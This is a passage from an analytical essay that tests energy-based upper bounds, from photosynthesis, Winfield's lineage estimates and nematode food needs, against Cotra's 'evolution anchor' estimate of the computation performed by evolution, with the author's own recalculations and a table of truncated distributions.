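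Over the last billion years, that adds up to 2.1 × 10^30 joules, about 1/2,000 of the sunlight absorbed. At a brain's efficiency, this energy would be enough for 10^44 FLOP. The whole-body figure is more suitable because an animal has to feed its muscles and gut as well as its neurons. Using that figure gives 2 × 10^43 FLOP (own calculation).

This bound is still generous, because it assumes that animals ate everything plants produced and spent about a fifth of that energy on their nervous systems, as humans do. Winfield doesn't give the share that animals eat. If it were a tenth, for example, the bound would fall to 2 × 10^42 FLOP. Energy that passes from plants to prey to predators doesn't raise the bound, because each joule can be burned only once.

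Winfield also estimates a minimum, counting only the populations from which humans descend. He divides their history into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids. For each stage, he multiplies the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the number of generations and the population. He says "we can do little more than guess" at the population sizes, and he uses only 1,000 individuals for hominids and 10,000 for early mammals. His total is about 8,000 exajoules, but his result for every stage is ten times what his stated inputs give, so the total should be about 790. At the efficiency of a human body, 790 exajoules would be enough for 8 × 10^33 FLOP (own calculation).

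That is more than nine orders of magnitude below the bound from photosynthesis. The Earth's energy supply is well measured, but it narrows the estimate only after someone has decided which organisms count and how much of the energy their neurons used.

### Cutting a distribution at a bound

Combining a firm upper bound with a distribution means removing the probability above the bound and scaling up the rest, as Cotra did at the low end. The table shows the effect of each bound on the three-input example, whose 90% interval is 4.5 orders of magnitude wide (own calculation).

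| Upper bound | FLOP | Probability removed | New median (FLOP) | New width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, smallest reductions | 10^46 | 0.03% | 2 × 10^41 | 4.5 |
| Erdil, as published | 10^45 | 0.4% | 2 × 10^41 | 4.4 |
| Photosynthesis, brain efficiency | 10^44 | 2.5% | 2 × 10^41 | 4.2 |
| Photosynthesis, whole-body efficiency | 2 × 10^43 | 7% | 2 × 10^41 | 3.9 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | 6 × 10^40 | 66% | 10^40 | 2.3 |
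| Ahuja and Schmidt, food energy | 1.7 × 10^40 | 80% | 4 × 10^39 | 2.0 |

Only the last two bounds change the estimate much, and they are the two that fail the check. The others trim the upper tail.

Even the 7% in the fourth row is too high, because the calculation holds the bound fixed while the total varies. The bound assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, the bound varies from 2 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP, and the neural count varies with it. If every synapse needs 100 times as much computation as Cotra assumed, her total and the energy bound both rise a hundredfold, and the gap between them stays at two orders of magnitude.

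The distribution should be cut separately for each possible brain rate, using the bound for that rate. If the estimate and the bound share the whole error in FLOP/s per animal, only errors in the time span and the population can push the total over the bound. The cut then removes about 0.06% of the probability instead of 7%, or 6% instead of 24% if a tenth of the energy from photosynthesis goes to animals (own calculation).

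For the same reason, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader of Ahuja and Schmidt's summary thought the energy approach could be "an important robustness check for the evolution anchor", and Ahuja and Schmidt point out that their upper bounds are not far from Cotra's 10^41. An energy method that uses the brain's FLOP/s can check the number of animals and how active they were, but not the computation per synapse, because an error there would affect both results without changing how well they agree.

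A bound that doesn't use the brain's FLOP/s has to rely on physics alone, and it is very loose. At 300 K and 100 erasures per FLOP, the energy from photosynthesis would be enough for 7 × 10^48 FLOP (own calculation), more than seven orders of magnitude above the median.

### When a simulation needs more energy than the animal

Energy bounds also don't apply to every version of the total. An animal's food limits the work its cells can do, but not the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to imitate those cells in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the molecules of a human brain is 21 orders of magnitude above the brain's own limit of 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The figure doesn't break any physical law, because the brain doesn't do the arithmetic needed to simulate how its molecules move and react.

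Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, conjectures that simulating any complex system takes more energy than the system itself uses. He estimates that a computer simulating the nervous system of *C. elegans* uses 2,000 times as much energy as the living animal, and that the AlphaGo machine used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol during a two-hour game of Go. Both comparisons depend on the hardware of the time, and the first is based on a 1-milligram animal, which is much heavier than the worm. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise say that rerunning evolution on computers might take more energy than the Earth ever received.

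An energy bound is therefore useful for estimating the least computation that would match what animals did. An estimate of the computation needed to simulate every branch of every neuron could reach 8 × 10^49 FLOP, above all the bounds in the table, without contradicting any of them.

### A cap on the number of worms

Energy is more informative about the population, because an animal's food needs don't depend on how anyone defines computation. Winfield gives 0.004 joules an hour for the 1-milligram animal. Energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of body mass, so a 1-microgram nematode, a plausible average, would need about 2 × 10^-5 joules an hour. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes would then use about 200 exajoules a year, or 7% of the energy captured by today's photosynthesis, and 10^22 would use two thirds of that energy (own calculation, as are the figures below).

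So 10^21 nematodes is easy to believe, while the upper end of her range would leave very little for the fungi, bacteria and larger animals that live on the same plants. If nematodes can't get more than a tenth of the energy captured by photosynthesis, there can't be more than about 1.5 × 10^21 of them. In the three-input example, this cap removes 38% of the population distribution, lowers the median of the total by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, and narrows the total's 90% interval from 4.5 orders to about 4.2.
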